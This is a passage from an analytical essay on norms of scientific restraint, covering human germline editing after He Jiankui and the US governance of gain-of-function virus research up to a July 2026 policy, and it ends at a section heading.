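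Without the letter, some laboratory would probably have done the deferred experiments in 1974. Others had gone on to develop gene cloning after Berg dropped his project in 1971, but after the letter's request to the whole field, even the inventors of the method held off on these experiments. The halt is good evidence that a norm can change what scientists do, but it doesn't show that this norm prevented a disaster, because the experiments would probably have been harmless.

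## Human germline editing

The organisers of Asilomar left the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, but it became urgent forty years later, when biologists had a cheap way to edit genes in living cells. Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and then using it to start a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change. It is also called germline editing, because eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them make up the germline. Scientists again asked their colleagues to hold back, and this time many countries also had rules against the practice, but in 2018 one scientist went ahead.

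### Editing patients and editing embryos

The best-known gene-editing tool is CRISPR-Cas9, which dates from 2012. It cuts both strands of the DNA at a chosen place, and the cell then repairs the cut, sometimes by copying a corrected sequence that scientists supply. Doctors already use CRISPR on patients' cells. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. An error in a patient's blood or liver cells may harm the patient, but the patient's children are unlikely to inherit it.

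A laboratory edits an embryo by injecting a gene-editing tool into an egg during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). If the edit works as intended, every cell of the future child carries it, including the cells that will become eggs or sperm. Later generations can inherit both the edit and any mistakes.

CRISPR sometimes cuts the wrong part of the genome, which biologists call an off-target change. A cut in the right place can also cause damage, because early embryos are poor at repairing double-stranded breaks. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos that had inherited one defective copy of a gene linked to blindness. Zimmer (2026) reports in The New York Times that the repair failed in about half of them and some lost the entire chromosome carrying the gene.

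Another hazard is mosaicism, in which some of an embryo's cells carry the edit and others do not, or carry a different one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* explains that mosaicism is hard to rule out because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing before it transfers the embryo. If one cell in five has a harmful change and the clinic tests five cells at random, the chance that all five look healthy is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%.

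Newer tools called base editors nick a single strand of DNA and change one letter. Egli's group tried them on embryos and posted the results in June 2026. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* says that this early version found no large deletions, though most of the edited embryos were mosaics. The version published in *Nature* in September did report large deletions, at a much lower rate than with CRISPR, and unpredictable changes elsewhere. Egli concludes in AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) that nobody can currently use the method safely to have a child.

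### A norm of "not yet"

In January 2015 two of those organisers, David Baltimore and Paul Berg, met in Napa, California, with Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR, and other scientists and lawyers. The group's article, *A Prudent Path Forward for Genomic Engineering and Germline Gene Modification* (Baltimore, Berg and colleagues, 2015), strongly discouraged any clinical use while discussion continued. *Don't Edit the Human Germ Line* (Lanphier, Urnov and colleagues, 2015) called on scientists to stop editing embryos even for research.

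The narrower position prevailed at a summit held in Washington in December 2015 by the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China. The organisers' closing statement called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social consensus that the particular use was appropriate. Laboratory work on embryos could continue. The norm therefore had a clear line at pregnancy, but it was not a taboo, because the statement described what would lift the prohibition.

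A committee of the US academies then set out more detailed conditions in *Human Genome Editing* (2017). Trials might be permissible for serious diseases if there were no reasonable alternative, good evidence of safety, and long-term follow-up of the children. The committee asked for continuing public involvement but did not insist on the broad consensus called for at the summit.

Congress gave the norm legal support in the same month as the summit by adding a rider to the annual spending bill. The rider forbids the FDA to consider any trial that involves an embryo with an intentional heritable change. Since researchers need the FDA's permission for such a trial, the rider effectively bans editing for pregnancy in the United States. It lapses unless Congress renews it each year. The Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?* describes how a House subcommittee dropped it in 2019 and the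 full committee restored it about two weeks later. The House text for fiscal 2027 includes it, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), the fullest survey of other countries' rules, covered 106 countries and found relevant laws, regulations, guidelines or treaty commitments in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it. The survey counted guidelines as well as statutes, so the 75 prohibitions range from non-binding guidelines to enforced law. China was among the 75, but in 2018 its ban was in health ministry rules that set no criminal penalty for editing.

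### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. In 2017 he began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV depend on to enter cells. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a Chinese court later disclosed a third child. None of the children needed editing to avoid catching HIV from their fathers, since clinics could already prevent that by washing the sperm. The changes differed from the natural CCR5 mutation that gives resistance, so nobody knew whether they would protect the children.

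The expert reports had helped persuade He Jiankui that the project was acceptable. The 2015 statement set conditions but named no one to judge whether a scientist had met them. The 2017 report said the need for caution did not amount to a prohibition, and he cited it to support his work. His experiment plainly failed the report's conditions, because there was a safer alternative and little evidence that the method was safe. Chinese investigators also said he had forged the ethics approval. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, however, he disputed how the norm applied rather than the norm itself, and the vague conditions made that easier.

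Several American scientists had known about the plan or the pregnancy. *The Untold Story of the "Circle of Trust"* (Cohen, 2019), an investigation in *Science*, identified many of them. Stephen Quake, in whose Stanford laboratory He Jiankui had trained, advised him to obtain ethics approval. Matthew Porteus, a gene therapy researcher at Stanford, said he had argued strongly against the project. Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's doctoral adviser, was listed on an unpublished manuscript about it, though his lawyers denied that he had done research on humans. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. In emails that the Associated Press obtained, Mello disapproved and wrote that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". He remained an adviser until after the births became public.

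None of them made the experiment public. A Stanford review cleared the university's researchers of misconduct and noted that they had raised concerns with He Jiankui. There was no obvious authority for them to alert, and scientists usually treat a colleague's unpublished work as confidential. Even so, their silence weakened the norm. The chance of exposure, q in the earlier inequality, depends on whether people who disapprove of a project report it. He Jiankui wanted credit, as any violator of the 1974 halt would have, but he could wait until the children were born to claim it.

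Scientists condemned the experiment within hours. More than 120 Chinese scientists signed a letter calling it crazy, and the organisers of a second summit, about to open in Hong Kong, called it irresponsible. Baltimore, who chaired that summit, spoke of "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two collaborators received shorter sentences. China then closed the gap in its law by making it a crime to implant an edited embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The change took effect in 2021.

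### Whether stigma deterred imitators

By April 2026 the three children were still the only people known to have had their genes edited before birth, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. Others had wanted to edit embryos too. STAT, a medical news site, reported that a fertility clinic in Dubai asked He Jiankui for training within weeks of his announcement. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a biologist in Moscow, said he hoped to implant edited embryos, at first to prevent HIV infection and later an inherited form of deafness. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he did not go ahead.

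He Jiankui was both disgraced and imprisoned, so it is hard to separate the deterrent effect of stigma from that of law. Technical immaturity would also have deterred many doctors even without stigma or legal punishment, especially after Egli's results in 2020.

The law cannot fully explain why commercial interest in editing embryos was so low before 2025 and then rose. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who edited embryos at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark that in six years he had seen no sign of anyone wanting to take the technique to the clinic, until several companies appeared in 2025. The law had not become more permissive in either the United States or China, but the tools had improved, and there were wealthy investors and a US administration friendly to reproductive technology. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School said in NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets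 a reboot* that some of what had been unthinkable might now become possible.

Mitochondrial replacement offers a useful comparison. It moves the nuclear DNA from a woman's egg into a donor's egg to avoid passing on a disease of the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. The American rider blocks this technique too, but John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, got around it by having the embryo transferred in Mexico, and a boy was born in 2016. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece later offered the procedure, and Britain had already legalised it. National laws did little to stop a technique that many doctors considered acceptable. Embryo editing did not spread in this way after 2018, which suggests that its worse reputation mattered. But mitochondrial replacement does not rewrite any genes and was closer to medical use, so technical difficulty could still explain why embryo editing did not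 spread.

### The dispute over a moratorium

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg and the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, published *Adopt a Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019). It asked governments to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, took part in international discussion for about two years, and concluded that the use was justified and had broad support at home. The moratorium would not have covered laboratory research or the treatment of patients' own cells. Its supporters thought that earlier statements had been too easy to read as permission, and that governments should say plainly that clinical use was not allowed for now.

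Doudna declined to sign. She preferred strict regulation to a moratorium, which she thought could last indefinitely and gave no path towards responsible use. Baltimore also opposed a moratorium, because he wanted rules that could adapt as the science changed. Both sides agreed that nobody should edit embryos for pregnancy yet, but they disagreed about whether a flat prohibition or published standards would be more likely to stop a scientist like He Jiankui, whose work would clearly fail such standards. His case somewhat favours prohibition, since he had read published conditions and decided that he met them, although he also ignored the prohibition that China already had.

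The academies continued to set conditions. In 2020 an international commission convened by the US academies and Britain's Royal Society described what a responsible first use would require. It said it was hard to imagine a test that could confirm, before pregnancy, that every cell in an embryo had been edited correctly. A third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that neither the safety evidence nor the public debate was sufficient.

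In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represent researchers and companies in gene therapy, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. They repeated the call that November, after reports about the new companies. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* asks regulators, funders and journal editors to deny legitimacy to anyone who pursues heritable editing outside established rules. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026) restated the case for a moratorium of at least ten years, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical and governance questions.

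These organisations have a commercial reason to defend the norm. Their members treat patients' own cells, and they fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage public trust in the whole field. Their motive resembles that of the biologists who wanted to avoid legislation in 1975. It may make the norm more durable, because the industry will keep defending its interests after public attention fades.

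### The companies

In the summer of 2025, Manhattan Genomics, also called Manhattan Project, became the first company to announce that it hoped to produce gene-edited babies. Its founders were Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur who had briefly been married to He Jiankui, and Eriona Hysolli, a biologist. Tie told NPR that the company would "draw the line at disease prevention", begin with mice, and seek regulators' approval. It closed after about four months. Tie attributed the closure to a conflict between the founders, while Hysolli told WIRED that a separate company of the same name in the Cayman Islands had undermined the venture's promise of transparency. Tie said that Hysolli had always known about the Cayman company.

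In March 2026 Tie founded Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and under independent ethics review. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) found that the company was testing its method on cells in New York that September.

Bootstrap Bio, in California, was less restrained. Its chief executive, Chase Denecke, said on a podcast that the company wanted to make people's lives better, not just stop them getting sick. He also discussed running trials of gene editing on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose regulation. *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, cites a Bloomberg report that the company might start pregnancies in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025. Denecke told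 WIRED that it had promising laboratory results but could not interest enough investors.

Preventive, based in San Francisco, has the most money. It announced $30 million in funding in October 2025, and its backers include Brian Armstrong, who heads the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI. The company says it works only on preventing inherited disease. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was considering the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries where Baylis and colleagues had found bans with possible exceptions. In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, one of the reporters said executives had privately claimed to have found a couple willing to take part. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate and said there would be no baby until research had shown the method to be safe.

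The promises are easy to make now because no company is ready to start a pregnancy. Harrington's promise lets Preventive decide for itself when the evidence is good enough, as He Jiankui did. Armstrong has also spoken privately about IVF clinics increasing children's bone density, which goes beyond the disease prevention Preventive describes.

The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related method, prime editing, told Undark that its written licences forbid any use on the human germline. That could obstruct a company, but nonprofit laboratories do not need a licence for their own research. The US government has refused for three decades to fund research that creates or destroys embryos, so researchers who want to continue have to find private backers. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos for disease risks and for traits such as height and intelligence, will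 support the next stage of Egli's work. Preventive has recruited one of the inventors of prime editing and, as an adviser, Paula Amato, a fertility specialist and former president of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine.

Egli's experiments also raised the question of what the norm forbids. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories and that the Columbia team might have broken it. Any such agreement was weak, since Egli had edited embryos in 2020, researchers in China had used base editors on them since 2017, and the 2015 summit had approved this kind of research. Komor's worry makes more sense as a concern about what comes next, because each improvement in the laboratory weakens the safety argument against using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

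As far as anyone knows, the norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos still holds at the end of 2026, but some scholars and governments are reconsidering it. South Africa's research ethics council added a section on heritable editing to its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a national meeting in October that began a wider consultation. In *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that a main reason for the prohibition would weaken if scientists could make edits reversible. Others want firmer rules. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) describes Lainie Friedman Ross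 and Emily Packard Dawson's call for enforceable international standards.

### What the norm may cost families

Advocates of embryo editing argue that the norm against it leaves some families with a preventable disease. Hysolli asks whether it is more ethical to use a safe tool against an inherited disease or to withhold it. Harrington has estimated that editing could cost a few thousand dollars per cycle. Gene therapy for a patient often costs millions and may come after the disease has done permanent damage.

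Critics reply that most couples at risk already have a good alternative. Fyodor Urnov, a Berkeley geneticist who joined the 2015 call to stop editing embryos, points out that when each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene, each embryo has only a one-in-four chance of having the disease. An IVF clinic can test the embryos and transfer a healthy one.

Screening fails if every embryo will inherit the disease, for instance when both parents have the same recessive condition. Such couples are rare. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, described in Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year might benefit from editing. The 2020 commission estimated that India might have up to 200 such couples with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands with sickle cell disease.

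Amato would eventually extend editing to couples who produce few embryos. A couple with only two embryos, each with a one-in-two chance of the disease, has a one-in-four chance of getting no healthy embryo from that cycle. But laboratories have to edit an embryo before it is old enough to test, so they would also edit the healthy ones.

For now the norm does families little harm, because no safe procedure exists. If one did, the norm would seriously harm a small number of people, mostly in poorer countries that the present companies are not trying to serve. Some advocates concede that disease prevention is not the main attraction. Max Berry, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that preventing disease offered little benefit and that germline modification was only for enhancement. Traits such as intelligence depend on very many genes, and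 Egli doubts that anyone could edit more than about five in one embryo. If editing many more became possible, far more parents would be tempted, and the norm would face much greater pressure.

### The five tests

Scientists at many laboratories could have injected CRISPR into an embryo and transferred it to a uterus, as He Jiankui did with a small team. Fewer were tempted to, because the medical market was tiny and the main reward for going first was fame. His imprisonment made that reward less attractive.

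Law and immature technology explain much of the restraint. Either might have been enough in the United States, where a trial cannot legally begin and the safety evidence would not support one. The norm matters more in its own right where a clinic could legally operate or where nobody would enforce a ban.

The norm appears often in the record, though more as a standard to meet than as an absolute ban. He Jiankui, who claimed to have met the experts' conditions, and Harrington, who denied that his company had already found a couple, both expected to be judged by the norm.

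Reactions to the 2018 breach were severe and nearly universal, and they led to new law in China. Reactions to the companies' plans were more divided, with scientific societies condemning them and investors and several respected scientists supporting them. These supporters would mostly say that they accept the norm against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique is safe, so their support is not a breach. But it does show that the stigma no longer applies to everyone who prepares for such a pregnancy.

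The norm against germline editing did not prevent the births of the first three gene-edited children. Without it, some clinics would probably have offered embryo editing after 2018, as clinics did with mitochondrial replacement, and a few more children would likely have been born with unpredictable mutations. The norm has never had to restrain anyone with a safe and profitable method. If such a method is developed, the norm's survival will depend on its requirement for social consensus, which there is no agreed way to measure.

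## Gain-of-function research on viruses

In January 2012, nearly forty years after the recombinant DNA letter, influenza researchers announced a voluntary halt of their own. They ended it a year later, still convinced the work was safe and necessary. Virologists have argued about the research ever since. Most of the restraint since then has come from the US government, which pays for much of the research.

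### What the term covers

In genetics, a gain of function is any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such mutations often arise in nature, and scientists also create them to learn how viruses spread and cause disease (Congressional Research Service, *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, 2025). The public dispute is about the small share of experiments that might make a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) more contagious or deadly, especially those that could start a pandemic.

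Even this narrower meaning has no agreed boundary. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, insisted that it had not. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, attributes the dispute to differing definitions. Paul meant any research that made a virus more harmful, which the Wuhan work did, while Fauci meant research that required a special government review, which the NIH had decided the Wuhan work did not.

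Another difficulty is that nobody knows for certain what an altered virus will do until someone has made it. American rules have therefore applied to experiments that scientists could "reasonably anticipate" would produce a dangerous one. Some researchers objected that if they could predict the result, they would not need the experiment. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether anyone should have started it. He is right, but honest experts can still disagree about what an experiment will produce. They are much less likely to disagree about whether someone has fired a gas shell or started a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

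### The pause of 2012

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. A US advisory board on biosecurity, which had no power to censor anyone, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 the board reversed this advice and recommended publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

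*Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) announced a 60-day pause while the argument over publication continued. Its 39 signatories, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed not to do research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals, or experiments with live viruses that could already pass between ferrets. Other work on H5N1 could continue. The pause covered the laboratories that mattered most, since both groups responsible for the disputed studies had signed.

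The signatories defended the experiments as safe and important, and said they needed time to find solutions amid an intense public debate. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports Fouchier's admission that the organisers were worried the government would move to stop the work. He added, "It's a pity that it has come to this." In the earlier inequality, their own aversion, A, was close to zero, and they held back because of the sanction they feared, S. The molecular biologists of 1974 had also feared outside control, but they had real doubts about the safety of their experiments.

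The researchers extended the pause well beyond 60 days. According to Nature's *Freeze on mutant flu research set to thaw*, experts at one meeting agreed to lift it only when funders and regulators had settled the conditions for doing the work safely. The meeting also led to a public relations campaign for the research. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had met these conditions and others nearly had. Three months later, 40 researchers declared the pause over in a letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They acknowledged that the work carried risks but said the benefits were greater, because a virus able to spread among mammals might emerge in nature anyway.

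Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* notes that laboratories in the Netherlands, Canada and China could resume work, while US-funded laboratories had to wait for a decision from the US government. The NIH issued its rules that February. The pause therefore ended when the people who wanted to resume the experiments judged that conditions were good enough, without waiting for every country to agree.

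### Critics and defenders

Some virologists thought the work should not resume at all. Wain-Hobson (2013), in *Pandemic influenza viruses*, argued that the experiments would neither help predict a pandemic nor lead to better vaccines, the two main reasons scientists had given for doing them.

In 2014, several accidents at American government laboratories strengthened the critics' case. Staff shipped live anthrax bacteria they believed were dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they happened at the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose safety procedures should have been among the best in the world.

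The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, responded that researchers should curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. It also wanted the work compared with safer ways of answering the same questions. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined a rival group, Scientists for Science, which replied that the work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. This group said the risks and benefits are difficult to weigh accurately because the results of research are often unexpected.

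If the benefits are difficult to estimate, it is difficult to show that they justify the risk of a pandemic. But the critics' demand was also hard to meet. The Congressional Research Service points out that no single body in the United States collects reports of laboratory accidents, and many incidents never become known outside the institution where they happened. Some researchers think this makes a reliable assessment unlikely, while others note that experts in other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data.

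Much of the disagreement is about whether knowing which mutations are dangerous changes what health authorities do. Defenders of the research say this knowledge helps authorities decide which animal viruses to watch and which vaccines to stockpile. Critics would rather spend the money on vaccines that work against many strains, or on making any vaccine faster, neither of which requires creating a new threat. A laboratory that enhances a virus gets much of the scientific credit, while an escaped virus could harm people everywhere, so researchers' own interests give them too little reason to be careful.

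### Why no taboo formed

Some of the most respected flu researchers in the world defended the experiments and said that the work should go ahead. By contrast, many army officers disliked gas, and leading geneticists condemned He Jiankui within hours. Fauci and Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, praised the scientists for pausing, but the NIH had paid for both studies. A young virologist who wanted a career in the field had little reason to think that colleagues would disapprove of such work.

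Flu researchers also said that their experiments might protect millions of people from the next pandemic, whereas defenders of poison gas could only compare it with other weapons. A norm against the flu research therefore conflicted with the medical profession's own norm of preventing disease.

No clear line separated acceptable experiments from unacceptable ones, since almost any experiment that changes a virus might make it slightly better at something. The critics did not propose such a line. The Cambridge Working Group asked for a calculation of risks and benefits, which people who hold a taboo refuse to make. That request reflected an ordinary norm of caution, and scientists who shared the norm could still disagree about any particular experiment.

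### Rules tied to money

On 17 October 2014 the US government paused funding for research that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air. SARS and MERS viruses are coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease. The NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. Agencies could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

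The government used the pause to hold two public symposia, commission a risk-benefit analysis and ask its biosecurity board for advice. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, lifted the pause for its own research and replaced it with a review system. A panel above the NIH would examine any proposal likely to produce a highly transmissible and virulent human pathogen. It would consider whether there was a safer way to answer the research question, and whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. This last test, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, discourages scientists from building a virus that would not otherwise threaten anyone.

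The panel reviewed only four projects in seven years. It approved two with changes and rejected one, and the department funded only the less risky part of the other. But Epstein cites a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the work was escaping review. The NIH decided which proposals to send to the panel, and it had an interest in the research it funded.

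In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, though narrower than it had first proposed (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter rules, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, The New York Times, 2024). Epstein criticised it for dropping the "No Blue Sky" principle.

### Stigma after the pandemic

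Covid-19 drew the public into what had been a dispute among specialists. The pandemic began in Wuhan, whose Institute of Virology had studied and modified related coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. Many virologists think the virus came from an animal, as most new human viruses do, and passed to people at a market. Others suspect a laboratory accident. The NIH says the viruses in the project it funded were too genetically different to have been the source. Epstein found in 2025 that both explanations still lacked definitive evidence.

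Imperiale, Casadevall and colleagues (2022), in *Virology in Peril and the Greater Risk To Science*, complained that people now viewed all virological research with suspicion, and that criticism of gain-of-function work had spread to almost any genetic change to a respiratory pathogen. The following year 156 virologists published a call for "rational discourse". Bahry (2023), in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, replied that scientists had themselves damaged public trust by playing down a possible laboratory origin of COVID-19 too early, and that the riskiest experiments had smaller benefits than the virologists implied.

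This was stigma in the full sense, but it restrained research poorly. Disapproval changes behaviour when people can avoid it by behaving differently. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023) report, in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, a workshop's finding that the worrying experiments are a very small fraction of biological research. If the public distrusts every virologist, the large majority who never do such experiments gain little from avoiding them and have a reason to side with the few who do.

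### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order adopted a broader definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and ended federal funding for it in "countries of concern" such as China. It also required agencies to suspend existing projects until a permanent policy was ready. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch, then a professor there, cautiously supported the new rules, though several other experts thought the wording was too vague.

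The White House missed the 2 September 2025 deadline for the permanent policy by almost eleven months. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the White House also missed an August deadline for rules on synthetic DNA and RNA, and that two advisers who wanted strict limits lost their NIH contracts that month. Jeffery Taubenberger, who had signed the 2012 pause but had long supported gain-of-function research, now led Fauci's old institute.

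In July 2025 the NIH suspended 40 projects, and both sides criticised its choices. ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that some of the suspended research was essential to public health. Critics of gain-of-function work complained that the list included low-risk bacteria and fungi but almost no viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and one of the fiercest critics, said the NIH officials in charge of virology had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their projects. They may instead have read the order's definition more narrowly than he did. Either way, the order depended on officials who did not share its drafters' view.

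### The policy of July 2026

The White House finally released its policy on 28 July 2026. *U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)* defines research as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
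- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that fills hospitals. Research on any microbe or toxin can qualify, whether or not the agent could cause a pandemic.

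Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the definition. If a project might meet it, a new independent board must review the plans and any changes meant to keep the work outside the definition. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called this the first "explicit prohibition" on such research.

Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their work falls into either category, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements. A violator can lose current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. If audits always detected false statements, a scientist who lied once would face an average of at most 15 months without new grants, in addition to any loss of current ones. Agencies may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's, which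 gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff.

The policy affects privately funded research only indirectly. A university that takes federal funds for life sciences must examine all its research in the field and report each year any gain-of-function work that someone else pays for, but it does not have to stop that work. The policy only encourages companies that take no federal money to adopt similar checks, although failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal funds. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the private sector does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. According to the policy, stopping the work everywhere would require new legislation.

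Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in countries of concern or by foreign institutions on a government list. For other foreign research, they must check that the laboratory meets American safety standards. Designing a pathogen only on a computer is still allowed unless a listed foreign entity is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that a new group of officials will only monitor the use of AI in biology.

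ASM (2026) objected to the policy's broad definitions, its ambiguous distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research, and its high penalties. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

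The 2025 suspensions support the complaint about vagueness. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Reardon's article, reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some of the others studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects would stay suspended until the government had set up the board, for which the policy allowed 90 days, and issued detailed guidance, for which it allowed 120 days.

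A less convincing objection comes from the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran, who asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another oversight committee would fill. The old system probably did leave a gap, since the agency that funded the research decided what the panel would see, and the panel completed four reviews in seven years.

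### Norm, law or partisan stigma

The July policy is a soft rule with unusually severe penalties. Grant recipients must also accept that complying with it is material to the government's decision to pay them, so a false statement could get them sued for defrauding the government. The policy is close to enforced law for scientists who depend on federal grants, but little more than advice for companies that use their own money.

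Concern about the research is bipartisan. The Obama administration imposed the funding pause, the first Trump administration set up the review panel, and the Biden administration widened the rules. In *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Moffit points out that the Risky Research Review Act is sponsored by a Republican, Rand Paul, and a Democrat, Gary Peters. The bill would create an independent board to review federal funding for high-risk research.

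The stigma is more partisan. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus behind Covid-19 probably came from a laboratory or research accident, while the Democratic minority said that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained plausible. Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had asserted that gain-of-function research in Wuhan created the virus. Many virologists see the new policy as punishment for something unproven and are unlikely to defend it if a later government wants to drop it.

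A new president could withdraw the policy as easily as Trump replaced Biden's. Some form of federal review would probably survive, because every administration since 2012 has kept one, but the outright ban is much less secure. The restrictions on foreign institutions have a firmer basis because the list draws on a law Congress passed in 2022.

Soft rules can outlast many governments if the people they apply to accept them. The NIH guidelines that grew out of Asilomar have lasted for nearly fifty years under presidents of both parties, and the NIH (2026) did not propose replacing them with a policy for all biological hazards until August 2026. Scientists helped write the guidelines, which became less strict as the evidence improved. The ban on gain-of-function research has not yet had that kind of help from scientists or been relaxed in response to evidence. An act of Congress would make the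 ban more durable but would not make virologists agree with it.

### The five tests

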